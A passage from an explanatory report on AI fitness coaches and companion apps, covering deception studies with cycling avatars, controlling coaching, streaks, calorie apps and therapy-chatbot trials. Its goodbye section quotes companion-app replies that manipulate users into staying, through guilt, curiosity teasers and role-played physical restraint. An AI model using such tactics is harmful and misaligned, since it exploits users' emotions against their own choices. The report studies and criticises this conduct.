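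The faster ride at 102% also tired the riders' muscles more. The loss of maximum force in their thigh muscles was 14% greater than after the honest ride, and the muscles recovered less in the next 15 minutes. Ansdell, Howatson and colleagues (2018), in *Deception improves time trial performance in well-trained cyclists without augmented fatigue*, got a different result over four kilometres. Their ten cyclists beat their baseline by 5.8 seconds against a 102% avatar, with more lactate in their blood but no measurable increase in muscle fatigue. Because each study had so few riders, the safest reading is that a small lie can cause extra physical strain, but nobody yet knows how much.

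Deception gave no extra benefit over a longer distance. In *Deception has no Acute or Residual Effect on Cycling Time Trial Performance*, Jones, Williams and colleagues (2015) divided 20 trained men into two groups of ten for 16.1-kilometre rides. Riders in one group raced against an accurate copy of their own fastest ride and improved by 23 seconds, while those in the other raced against a copy secretly made 2% faster and improved by 19 seconds. The deceived riders found the effort harder than in their earlier ride, and their mood was 1.3 points lower on an 11-point scale. The honest group had no such drop in mood. When everyone rode alone again a few days later, neither group was significantly faster than before.

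In *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*, a commentary on this research, Shei, Adamic and colleagues (2017) argue that the lie was too big. Jones and colleagues had raised the avatar's speed, not its power, by 2%, and matching that speed would take nearly 6% more power. This fits the failure of the 105% avatar, and it would explain the riders' low mood, since they thought they were losing to themselves. It may not be the whole explanation, because the distance was four times as long, and with ten riders in each group the trial could have missed an extra gain of a few seconds. Shei and colleagues were also defending their own earlier results.

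### When riders learn the truth

Those earlier results come from *Using Deception to Establish a Reproducible Improvement in 4-Km Cycling Time Trial* (Shei, Thompson and colleagues, 2016), which used much the same set-up as Stone's, with 14 trained cyclists and an avatar set to 2% more power than their baseline. A day before the last ride, the researchers told the cyclists about the deception. The cyclists then raced the same avatar, this time knowing that it was faster than their baseline.

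Ten of the 14 riders had improved when they were deceived about the avatar's power, and those ten kept their gains when they knew the truth. They also paced themselves the same way and found the effort no harder. For most of these riders, then, knowing the avatar's true power evidently didn't cancel its effect, as Stone and colleagues had worried it might.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears, partly because the researchers singled out the ten riders who improved. Some riders have an unusually slow day when they set their baseline, so they are more likely to beat it in later rides whatever anyone tells them, and the ten probably include some of these people. Medical Xpress' *Performance improved even after athletes learned of deception* (2014) reports an average gain of 2.1% in the last ride for the whole group, which would avoid this problem, but the published paper claims lasting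 gains only for the ten. The informed ride also always came last, so practice may have helped, and there was no ride against an honest avatar for comparison.

Even if the gains were real, the riders had already been deceived once. By the last ride they knew that the avatar was faster than their baseline and that they had raced it before. Those who had kept up with it had good reason to think they could do so again, because their confidence by then rested on their own performance, even though it may have begun with a lie.

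None of these experiments could settle whether the lie is necessary, because none had cyclists who had never been deceived race an avatar they knew was 2% stronger than their baseline. If those cyclists rode as fast as deceived riders, the lie would add nothing. Stone and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but suspect that riders told the truth would do worse, because earlier studies found that people perform better against an opponent they expect to beat. Shei's results give some reason to doubt this but don't rule it out.

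The question about false praise in the runner's case also remains open. The cyclists were told that their target had been false, but their own times were real, so they still had something to be confident about. If an app told the runner that her "excellent" pace was slower than her average, she would not.

### Whether a coach needs to deceive

The five experiments tested 64 cyclists, nearly all of them well trained and three of them women. At best, a small lie about a short ride seems to gain them another 1% or 2% over an accurate avatar. For someone who takes an hour to run 10 kilometres, 1% is 36 seconds. None of the experiments tested running, but even if the effect carried over, it is hard to see why the runner, who wants to feel fit again, would want an app to mislead her for so small a gain.

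The risk is also different outside a laboratory. Shei told Medical Xpress that the brain seems to have a kind of governor that limits effort "so you don't overheat, or run out of gas". If that is right, a false pace works by using up a safety margin. Stone's riders were healthy, and researchers monitored their hearts and breathing and told them the truth at the end. The runner may be alone on a hot evening with a sore knee. She decides how hard to push partly from what her watch shows, so a false figure keeps her from judging the risk properly.

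Repeated deception would probably also lose its effect, though these studies didn't test it. A rider who discovers that one avatar was false has reason to doubt the next, and someone who uses an app every day has many chances to discover a deception. The app's true feedback would then lose its benefit too.

An honest coach can keep most of the benefit. Racing the honest avatar alone cut 23 seconds from riders' times over 16.1 kilometres, and they didn't feel worse for it. To improve times further, a coach could set the avatar slightly faster and explain why: "This is 2% more power than last time. Your rides vary by about that much anyway, so it should be within reach." The rider can then decline if her legs are sore. For cyclists like those in Stone's study, the sentence about variation would be accurate, and it offers the reassurance the lie was supposed to provide.

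Honesty also means giving bad news, which a developer may fear will drive people away. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that criticism lowered people's motivation and sense of competence compared with praise. The drop was much smaller when criticism was compared with neutral feedback or no feedback. Criticism also seemed to do less damage when it explained how to improve, when it measured people against an objective standard rather than each other, and when the task was interesting.

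A coach can apply this to the slow run that the invented app called excellent. "That was 20 seconds per kilometre slower than your average" is accurate but does little to help her improve. If her data support it, the app could add that she ran the first kilometre much faster than the rest, and suggest starting the next run at a pace where she can still talk. She can try that on Friday and see whether the last kilometre feels easier.

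## Guilt, shame and anger as motivators

After telling a runner that her last run was slow, a coach could suggest an easier start on Friday or add, "You've let me down." The runner might go out on Friday either way. Many sports coaches believe this kind of pressure makes people perform better, and over a single afternoon they may sometimes be right. Psychologists usually distinguish guilt, which is about something one has done, from shame, which is about the kind of person one is. A coach can provoke either, or frighten people with anger, and all three produce controlled motivation, in which people act because they feel pressured.

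### Six controlling strategies

*A Review of Controlling Motivational Strategies from a Self-Determination Theory Perspective* (Bartholomew, Ntoumanis and Thøgersen-Ntoumani, 2009) divides controlling coaching into six strategies. The table pairs the paper's examples with invented app equivalents.

| Strategy | Example with people | App equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards used as leverage | A gymnast's coach awards stars for exceptional performances until the stars become her main reason for training | "Two more runs by Sunday or you lose your discount." |
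| Controlling feedback | "I would like you to do even better in the next game" | "Good. I expect a faster run on Friday." |
| Excessive personal control | A coach decides where gymnasts live, how long they train and what they eat | The app sets the goal itself and asks about every late night |
| Intimidation | A basketball coach yells because he thinks frightened players play better | "Skip Wednesday and you'll humiliate yourself at the race." |
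| Comparison that puts self-worth at stake | A coach ranks athletes in public | "Eighth out of nine this week. Is that who you want to be?" |
| Approval withdrawn after failure | A coach ignores athletes who have lost | Three cheerful sentences after a run, and "Noted." after a missed one |

Most of the research behind this list concerns parents and teachers, and Bartholomew and colleagues call the list preliminary. At the time, nobody had measured the effects of withdrawn approval in sport, although athletes had described it in interviews. Bartholomew and colleagues expected intimidation, guilt and withdrawn approval to do the most harm, because a coach who uses them exploits the relationship with the athlete. They expected rewards to do less harm.

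A reward can also have opposite effects depending on how the coach uses it. In 1980, Ryan found that scholarships lowered American college footballers' enjoyment of their sport but raised that of wrestlers and female athletes, who received them less often and took them as a sign of ability. Ryan suspected that football coaches used the money as a threat. A later study supported this, finding that the coach's behaviour mattered more than whether an athlete had a scholarship. An insurer's discount for regular running could also have either effect, depending on whether the app mentions it once as good news or brings it up every time the runner stays at home.

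Excessive personal control includes close monitoring, and an app with access to a watch monitors its user all day. In classroom research, monitoring reduced pupils' interest in an activity, particularly when the observer said they were there to evaluate. A fitness app must collect data, but it doesn't need to comment on every reading.

Withdrawn approval would be easy to miss in an app's transcripts because each message might look harmless. "Noted," for example, is a polite reply to someone who has missed a run. The developer would have to compare the coach's replies after good and bad weeks, across many users, to discover that its warmth depended on the user's performance.

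### What athletes report about their coaches

The largest body of evidence is about supportive coaching, so it is only indirect evidence about pressure. Mossman and colleagues pooled 131 samples, totaling 38,844 people, to measure how strongly a coach's support for autonomy correlated with other variables. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Correlation with support for autonomy |
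|---|---|
| General well-being | 0.48 |
| Autonomous motivation | 0.39 |
| Performance | 0.21 |
| Motivation from guilt or shame | 0.16 |
| Burnout | −0.27 |
| Controlling behaviour by the coach | −0.37 |

These figures include a correction for imprecise questionnaires, and the raw correlations are a little weaker. The link with performance is modest, with a correlation of 0.21 accounting for only about 4% of the differences in performance between athletes. Athletes with supportive coaches also reported slightly more motivation from guilt or shame, so a supportive coach evidently doesn't stop people putting pressure on themselves.

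About three-quarters of the studies measured everything at one time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A supportive coach may make athletes happier, but happy athletes may also judge their coach more kindly, and coaches may find it easier to support athletes who are already keen. In a few studies that followed athletes for longer, support predicted enjoyment of the sport a year later and well-being across two seasons. That makes it more plausible that support comes first, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

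The analysis also can't show what happens when a coach applies pressure. The correlation of −0.37 means that supportive coaches tend to be less controlling, but plenty of coaches are both or neither. Mossman and colleagues found too few studies of controlling coaching to compare its effects with those of support.

Jauvin and Massaro (2026) studied both styles in 72 athletes from five teams at a Canadian university during two weeks of pre-season training. The athletes rated their coaches and their state of mind three times. They also wore chest straps that recorded their heartbeat for five minutes before each session and again ten minutes after it. Athletes who saw their coach as more controlling felt more frustrated in their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, and the more frustrated athletes reported more burnout.

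Athletes with more controlling coaches also showed a larger rise in physical stress over a session. Controlling coaches might run harder sessions, so the rise may reflect exertion rather than fear. The analysis adjusted for coffee, gender and body mass, but not for how hard people had trained. An experiment by Reeve and Tseng, which Jauvin and Massaro cite, gives better evidence that control causes stress. Students in that experiment showed more stress with a controlling teacher than with a supportive one.

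Among athletes whose coaches were equally controlling, the more frustrated ones had a smaller rise in stress. Jauvin and Massaro suggest that these athletes had mentally withdrawn from their sport. An app that reads heart data from a watch might wrongly record them as calm.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, controlling coaching also went with more engagement, meaning energy, dedication and absorption in the sport. The researchers suggest that pressure may work for a while at the start of a season, or that some athletes couldn't switch off because they felt afraid or guilty. But the link appears only when the statistical model holds supportive coaching and the athletes' needs constant. Without those adjustments, athletes with more controlling coaches were if anything slightly less engaged (−0.15), a difference that chance could explain. The average rating for controlling behaviour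 was also only 2.3 out of 7, so few of these athletes can have had a very harsh coach.

### Whether a warm relationship softens pressure

Some coaches think they can be hard on athletes who know their coach cares about them. Lefever, Flamant and colleagues (2025), in *Does a Closer Coach-athlete Bond Buffer or Exacerbate the Detrimental Effects*, tested this with 179 competitive volleyball players in Flanders. The players rated how controlling and how warm their coach was, how much they had improved since the previous season, and how anxious and burnt out they felt. They also described how they respond when a coach presses them to do something they don't want to do.

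Players with more controlling coaches reported worse performance, more anxiety before matches and more burnout. Warmth didn't protect them. When the coach was at least as warm as average, more control went with more "compulsive compliance", which means obeying a demand without accepting it. Players who complied this way reported worse performance and more anxiety. The researchers didn't find this pattern with cold coaches. They think players with a warm but controlling coach feel torn between resisting the pressure and pleasing someone they like.

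Players whose coaches were both warm and controlling were also more likely to tell themselves that the coach meant well and to adjust their priorities willingly. This response had no clear relation to performance, anxiety or burnout, although it seems healthier.

The study relied on a single questionnaire, so it can't show what caused what. A player who is having a bad season may provoke a coach into being more controlling, or may just remember the coach that way. Of the 321 players who agreed to take part, 139 didn't finish, and they may have differed from the rest. An earlier study found no relationship between controlling coaching and coaches' ratings of athletes' performance. Still, the questionnaire results don't support the idea that affection makes pressure safe. This matters for AI coaches because most of them are friendly. If people respond to software in the same way, "I'm disappointed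 in you" could put more pressure on the runner when it comes from a coach she has chatted with for months.

### Angry halftime talks

The best evidence for harshness comes from basketball. *Leadership in the Locker Room* (Staw, DeCelles and de Goey, 2019) used 304 halftime talks that assistants recorded with 23 American high school and college teams during one season in the 1990s. Trained raters scored each talk from 1 to 5 for unpleasant emotions such as anger and disappointment. The researchers then measured how many more points the team scored than its opponent in the second half, adjusting for the halftime score and both teams' earlier records.

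Teams did better after more unpleasant talks, up to a score of 4.11 on the five-point scale, and worse beyond that. The average talk scored 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so the turning point was nearly four standard deviations above average and very few coaches can have passed it. Within the range where most talks fell, a more unpleasant talk went with a better second half.

This doesn't show that the anger caused the improvement. A coach who knows that a good team has been lazy may be angrier than one whose team is losing to better players, and the lazy team has more room to improve. Adjusting for the score and past results removes only part of this problem.

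Staw and colleagues therefore ran an experiment using three talks by one coach, rated low, average and high for unpleasantness. Each of 283 people who had played school or college sport heard 75 seconds of one talk, imagined being on the team, and said how hard it would try in the second half. Listeners expected less effort after the most unpleasant clip than after the average one. The average clip had no clear advantage over the mildest, except that those who heard it were more inclined to think the team should change its approach.

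The harshest clip was only about one standard deviation above the average talk, or roughly 2.5 on the scale. In real games, performance was still rising at that level. Perhaps players tolerate more from a coach they know than listeners do from a stranger, or perhaps the angrier coaches in the field study had teams that were due to improve anyway. Both parts of the research show that a coach can go too far, but the point at which this happens differs between them.

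Staw and colleagues explain that moderate displeasure helps by informing players that their current effort isn't good enough. If they're right, an app could give the runner the same information without any anger. It has her pace, plan and race date, so it can tell her directly that three runs a week won't prepare her for the race if she keeps missing them. A team also has only an hour in which to use any energy from the talk, while the runner needs a reason to go out again next week. Neither part of the research followed anyone that long.

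### Streaks, warnings and reminders

Apps seldom shout at people. More often they press them with a counter, a red number or a reminder at dinner time.

A streak counts how many days or weeks in a row someone has done something. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* summarises seven experiments with more than 4,000 people. In one, everyone did four strength exercises, but some learned that the app hadn't logged the last one. Of those with an unbroken record, 66% chose another strength exercise next, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. The rest switched to a different kind of exercise. A broken streak made people less likely to continue with the same activity, but this experiment doesn't show that it made them stop exercising.

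The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for the broken streak and weaker when they had a chance to repair it. Nearly half of the participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep a streak or repair one. A company that sells advertising or repairs can therefore profit from streaks that break easily.

Long streaks can matter a great deal to people. For *The dark side of streaking*, Ingalls, Larade and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 recreational runners who had run at least a mile every day for 100 days or more before their streak ended. Some had run with injuries to keep it going. One man said running had turned into "just sort of going out and doing the minimum". Several described something like grief in the weeks and months after their streaks ended, while others felt relieved.

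Yet all the runners who were physically able to run carried on, most started a new streak, and all still thought well of streaks. This is evidence that streaks don't simply destroy motivation. But Ingalls and colleagues recruited through a Facebook group for streak runners, and anyone who had given up running after a broken streak would probably have left the group.

A daily streak would be a poor fit for the runner in the example because her plan has three runs a week and she needs the other days to recover. The app could count weeks instead, but one bad week at work would reset a ten-week streak to zero. A running total avoids this because it stays at 30 sessions even if she misses the next three.

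In *Living well?*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly at what annoys and upsets people about fitness apps. They collected 58,881 posts on X about five of the highest-earning apps and kept the 13,799 that contained negative language, 61% of them about the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. Software sorted these posts into ten topics, and the researchers read 20 typical posts from each.

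One person didn't want to log a takeaway pizza because they were ashamed of eating it. Another was furious when the app warned them about sugar after they logged a banana. Someone missed one day just before reaching 100 days, and the counter went back to zero. Another person logged lunch, felt "miserably stuffed" and decided to go to the gym. A developer would probably count that gym visit as a success, even though its purpose was to make up for a meal.

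Because the researchers deliberately selected negative posts, their study can't show how common these experiences are. Many of the posts were also jokes. All of them date from before researchers lost access to X's data in early 2023, so they describe fixed notifications, not coaches built on current language models. Even so, it took strikingly little to provoke people. Many of the reminders just asked them to log a meal. People who turned these reminders into mock arguments with the app often added the reproach themselves, because they already felt bad about what they had eaten.

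Gentler wording would therefore solve only part of the problem. Someone who is ashamed of her dinner needs a way to skip the entry without another reminder an hour later. The sugar warning had a different fault. Like any red number that appears when a user passes a limit, it treated a banana the same as a dessert. A language model can easily tell the two apart. But it can also write a much more personal reproach than any fixed notification, and software that chooses reminders by how many people respond might learn to send such reproaches.

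Comparison with other users may hurt some people more than others. *Exercise or lie down?* (Cai and Li, 2024) surveyed 1,452 adults who used fitness apps. Comparing oneself with people who were doing better was associated with higher well-being among users with strong self-control, but lower well-being among those with weak self-control. The survey can't show which came first. If the comparison contributes to lower well-being, a leaderboard like Google's would do the most harm to people who already find it hardest to start exercising. If it were off by default, users who wanted it could turn it on with one tap.

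The repeated question about Bhatia's supplements was nagging, but there was no sign of an attempt to shame anyone. The reports about Google's coach for Fitbit users are anecdotes, which show how a coach can go wrong for one person but not how many others have had the same trouble.

### Pressure about food

Guilt about food can worsen an eating disorder, whereas guilt about a missed run usually just spoils an evening. Calorie-counting apps encourage some of the habits common in eating disorders, such as setting fixed limits, constantly recording food and exercising to "make up" for a meal. Sheen and colleagues cite interviews by Eikey in which app users with eating disorders said that their rigid rules and fixation on numbers had got worse. Surveys have also found a link between using these apps and eating disorder symptoms.

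It's unclear which way that link runs, because someone with an eating disorder may well look for a calorie counter. Much of the research also involved students or people who were already ill, so it doesn't establish the risk for an average user. Some people on X rejected the criticism, and one argued that the app wasn't to blame because so many people use it in a healthy way. Most users may do so, but the app can still harm others.

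Some targets would be dangerous for anybody. One person reported that MyFitnessPal had told them to eat minus 700 calories a day to reach their chosen weight. Sheen and colleagues explain that such apps base targets on the weight a user wants to reach rather than on public health advice. Users can see that a negative target is absurd, but they might not recognize the danger in a target of 900 calories, particularly if a friendly coach praised them for staying below it.

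Human coaches have done similar harm. Bartholomew and colleagues describe an elite gymnast whose coach tried to shame the gymnasts for eating food the coach disapproved of. She developed disordered eating and depression, and the researchers who studied her thought the coach's emphasis on comparison and winning had contributed a good deal.

A developer can set a minimum for calorie targets and leave out streaks for eating less. A conversational coach also needs to recognise requests that may signal a problem. If the runner asks how far she must run to cancel out her dinner, the coach would do better to tell her that she doesn't have to earn her dinner than to calculate a distance. If she keeps asking, it should explain why it is treating her question more as a possible sign that she needs help than as a training question, and suggest a doctor or an eating disorder service.

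### When someone asks for a harsh coach

Some people want pressure, like the participant in the GPTCoach study who asked for a "taskmaster". Many who choose a "tough" setting may just want a coach that doesn't flatter them or accept every excuse. A message like "You planned three runs and did none. Can you still do one before Sunday?" is blunt but contains no threat, insult or show of disappointment. A developer could offer this style first and see how many people still want something harsher.

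The volleyball study suggests why a developer shouldn't treat obedience as consent. A player who agrees with a demanding coach and one who obeys out of fear may both turn up on time and train hard. A developer also can't tell from the runner's completed sessions whether she still accepts the messages that preceded them. The AI coach has to ask her, and she has to be able to say no without defending herself.

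For her consent to be valid, she needs to know what she is choosing. She can learn very little from a label such as "tough love", so the app should show her the actual messages, including the one she would get after a week with no runs. It should also tell her that the evidence for harsh coaching is mostly about short-term effort and that some studies link such coaching to anxiety and burnout.

She also needs a real alternative. A gentle coach that costs more or gives worse advice would push her towards the harsh one, and an employer or club that selects the setting for her takes the choice away. Someone who asks for insults on the night after a bad run may feel that she deserves them, so the app could wait until the next day and ask again. It would be safer not to offer a harsh setting for food and weight at all, since the people most eager for it may include those with an eating disorder.

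A user should be able to withdraw consent immediately, with one tap or an ordinary sentence such as "not today". The coach shouldn't ask for a reason, reset her record or call her a quitter, because she would then have to endure more pressure to stop it.

A serious objection is that the runner may have chosen a harsh coach precisely because she knows she will want to give up on a rainy day, and a coach that eases off when she asks is no use to her. But if the coach stops when she was only being lazy, she misses a run and can turn the setting back on in the morning, whereas if it carries on when she is injured or close to breaking down, she may be hurt. She could still arrange in advance for the coach to ask once, "Is this one of the days you told me about?", and accept whatever she answers.

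Her consent should also expire. She chose the setting for one race, so the app could switch it off afterward and ask whether she wants it for the next one. The app should suspend it sooner if she gets ill, is injured or has several very bad nights in a row, because she agreed to the pressure when she was well.

Permission to be blunt about missed training doesn't extend to her body, her meals or her worth as a person, and it doesn't allow the app to tell her running group that she stayed at home. It also doesn't cover her subscription, so the app shouldn't call her a quitter if she cancels.

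## Emotional bonds in therapy-style and companion apps

A runner who likes her AI coach may start telling it things unrelated to running. After a month, the app's notes might record that work has been bad and that she sleeps poorly before Monday meetings. If she mentions at eleven at night that she argued with her sister, the app answers within seconds. Psychotherapists regard this kind of closeness as part of what makes treatment work, but a company that charges a monthly subscription for conversation can also use it to keep her talking.

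### The working alliance

Therapists call their working relationship with a client the working alliance. In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Bordin described it as agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks that should lead to them, and a bond of trust and liking. If a man is afraid of crowded trains, the goal might be to commute again and the first task to ride one stop. If he gets off before the doors close, the bond helps him admit it to his therapist.

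*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes the alliance as a strong factor in the success of in-person therapy. Treatment often requires people to do something unpleasant and report honestly on how it went, and they are more likely to do both if they see the point and trust the person asking. Early improvement may also explain part of the correlation between a good alliance and a good result, because a client who already feels better in the third week will probably think more highly of the therapist.

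Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire of 12 statements, each scored from 1 to 5. Some of the statements about the bond concern whether the therapist likes and appreciates the client. When the "therapist" is software, someone might agree with these statements because the conversations feel respectful, or because she believes the app is fond of her. Only the second reason involves a false belief, but researchers can't tell from the score which reason she had.

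### How software builds a bond

Stored conversations can make people feel remembered. Therabot, a therapy-style chatbot from Dartmouth College, drew on them for each reply, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. With a similar history, an AI coach can ask a runner a week later whether she has spoken to her sister. Developers use training and instructions to make the software sound warm. *The Digital Mirror* lists memory, steady non-judgemental listening and constant availability among the features that may make such apps engaging.

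These apps can work even when people know they aren't talking to a person. *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, notes that people who know an AI therapist can't judge them may fear evaluation less and disclose more. It also suggests that people can agree with software about goals and tasks more easily than they can bond with it.

The questionnaire scores nevertheless rise quickly. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression within five days of installing the app. The average alliance score was 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. Wysa's own staff took part in the research, and anyone who disliked the app on the first day had probably deleted it. Five days is also too short to show whether the relationship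 would survive a disagreement or a bad week, when a therapist most needs the client's trust.

### Trials of therapy-style apps

The best-known trial, reported in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025), tested Therabot in adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in Israel that gave distressed university students an app called Kai. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot that compared a therapy app, ChatMind, with ordinary ChatGPT. All three trials measured depression on the same 27-point questionnaire.

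| App | People | Comparison | Effect on depression | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 4 weeks | 210 adults | Waiting list | Scores fell 3.5 points more than on the waiting list | 3.59 out of 5, similar to outpatient therapy |
| Kai, 12 weeks | 995 students | Group therapy; waiting list | Scores fell 2.0 points more than on the waiting list | Higher alliance went with more use and more improvement |
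| ChatMind, 3 weeks | 147 adults | ChatGPT; no treatment | Better than no treatment (d = 0.47), no better than ChatGPT | Not measured |

Therabot users' depression scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for people on the waiting list. Users' anxiety and worries about weight also improved more, by about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports a 51% average reduction in users' depressive symptoms. That figure doesn't account for the improvement among people on the waiting list, which was more than half as large as the users' over eight weeks.

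The participants volunteered through a social media advertisement and knew whether they had the app. About 27% were already getting other treatment, and the sample was well educated, according to The Mental Elf. The trial also tested Therabot with human supervision, because staff read every reply after it was sent. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Someone who downloads a chatbot at home wouldn't normally have that protection.

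Kai was tested against face-to-face group therapy as well as a waiting list. Students with the app ended up 2.17 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than those in group therapy, and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no better than waiting for anxiety in this trial, which makes it a weaker comparison than it appears. The app's effect on depression was not significantly better than group therapy's, and the app made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

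ConsultantLive reports that among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% no longer had them after using Kai, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. These gaps look very large for an average difference of two points. Both results could be correct if many students started just above the cut-off, or if the most anxious gained the most. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the app's advantage in anxiety and well-being remained three months later, but about 35% of each group had dropped out by then. Kai, like Therabot, had human backup, in this case a support team on call day and night (EurekAlert!).

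Shoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai used it more and improved more. That fits the idea that the bond helps, but the researchers didn't assign anyone a stronger or weaker bond, and students may have warmed to the app because they were getting better. In the ChatMind pilot, people who talked to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them improved about as much as the ChatMind group, which is a reason to doubt that therapeutic technique caused much of the improvement. They were also more likely to finish their sessions (62%, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group). But with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the pilot could easily have missed a modest difference in improvement.

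Pooled results are less impressive than Therabot's. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which generative chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, meaning the average chatbot user would do better than about 58% of the comparison group. Under a stricter calculation, the range of plausible effects on depression included zero. The effect on anxiety wasn't statistically significant, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias. The chatbots also had no advantage in therapeutic alliance over other conversational programs. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports a trial that also found no benefit.

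Few of those trials followed people for more than three months. An older meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), found that the benefits peaked at about eight weeks and were gone by a three-month follow-up. On this evidence, a therapy-style app can probably give some people modest relief for a few months. Even that could matter, since there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

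### Six ways to answer a goodbye

A therapist ends a session when the time is up, but the company behind a companion app may have a reason to delay a user who says goodbye. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp tested how six of these apps respond to goodbyes. In each new conversation, they exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, which two people sorted by hand.

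They found six manipulative tactics. The table gives examples of each tactic, its share of the manipulative replies, and the average number of messages people sent after it in a later experiment. When the app replied with a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 messages.

| Tactic | Example | Share | Messages after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
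| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested |

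The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The replies came after only four exchanges on a new account, so the apps weren't responding to a long attachment.

The share of manipulative replies is 37% in one version of the paper and 43% in another. Out of 200 replies from each app, PolyBuzz produced 118 manipulative ones, Talkie 114, Replika 62, Character.ai 53 and Chai 27. The total is 374 out of 1,000 (37%) with Chai and 347 out of 800 (43%) without it. The versions most likely differ because they cover different apps, although a change in how the researchers classified the replies could have had the same effect. Both figures exclude a sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and produced no manipulative replies. Including it brings the rate down to 31% of 1,200 replies.

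This average depends heavily on which apps are included. The range, from 0% to 59%, is more informative because it shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics. The audit also can't show how often paying customers encounter the tactics, since the researchers wrote the goodbyes themselves and an app may respond differently to someone who has used it for a year.

### Why people stayed

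To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and received, at random, either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. They could end the conversation with a large button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

All five tactics kept people longer, though the longest average delay was under two minutes. People stayed 16 seconds on average after a plain farewell, compared with 98 seconds after "I want to say one more thing", when they also sent an average of 3.6 messages. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) bases its rise of "up to 14-fold" on that message count, and the figure applies only to this tactic. Most of the others produced between four and seven times as many messages as a plain farewell. The ratios are large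 partly because hardly anyone writes after a normal goodbye.

The researchers also asked people how they had felt when they read the reply. Enjoyment explained none of the effect, but curiosity explained much of it for "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, since a person can type an irritated answer quickly. One participant replied "weirdo...", which a company that counts messages would have recorded as engagement.

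Guilt didn't explain any of the effect either, which is surprising for a line like "I exist solely for you". But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to need a closer relationship. Nobody has yet run the experiment with people's own companions. Many participants were polite to Jessie, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied courteously.

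A second experiment, with 1,160 people, varied the length of the chat before the goodbye. Hinting at one more thing to say worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. So the most effective tactic in these experiments exploited ordinary curiosity and did not depend on a bond. We still don't know whether a strong bond makes the needier tactics more powerful, which matters more for people who talk to a companion every night.

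In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The plain farewell scored 46. The reply in which the app role-played grabbing the user's arm scored 74, "I exist solely for you" scored 70, and "one more thing" scored 43. The most effective tactic was also the one that put people off least, so a company that watched for complaints and cancellations might see no reason to remove it.

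A teaser that arouses curiosity as the user leaves would do badly on the disclosure test. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a webinar description of the research, reports that curiosity becomes less likely to keep people in a conversation once they perceive manipulative intent. An ordinary coach could use the same trick to keep a runner talking at midnight, by saying "Before you go, I noticed something about your last run." A coach with a useful observation can share it directly: "Your last kilometre was slow. We can look at it tomorrow."

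### Loneliness and heavy use

Users of companion apps can make a strong case that the comfort is real, and De Freitas himself supplies some of the best evidence for it. His *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI built for practical tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seems to have been mainly because people felt heard. Someone alone at eleven at night usually can't talk to a good friend instead, so a fair comparison has to include how she would otherwise have spent the evening.

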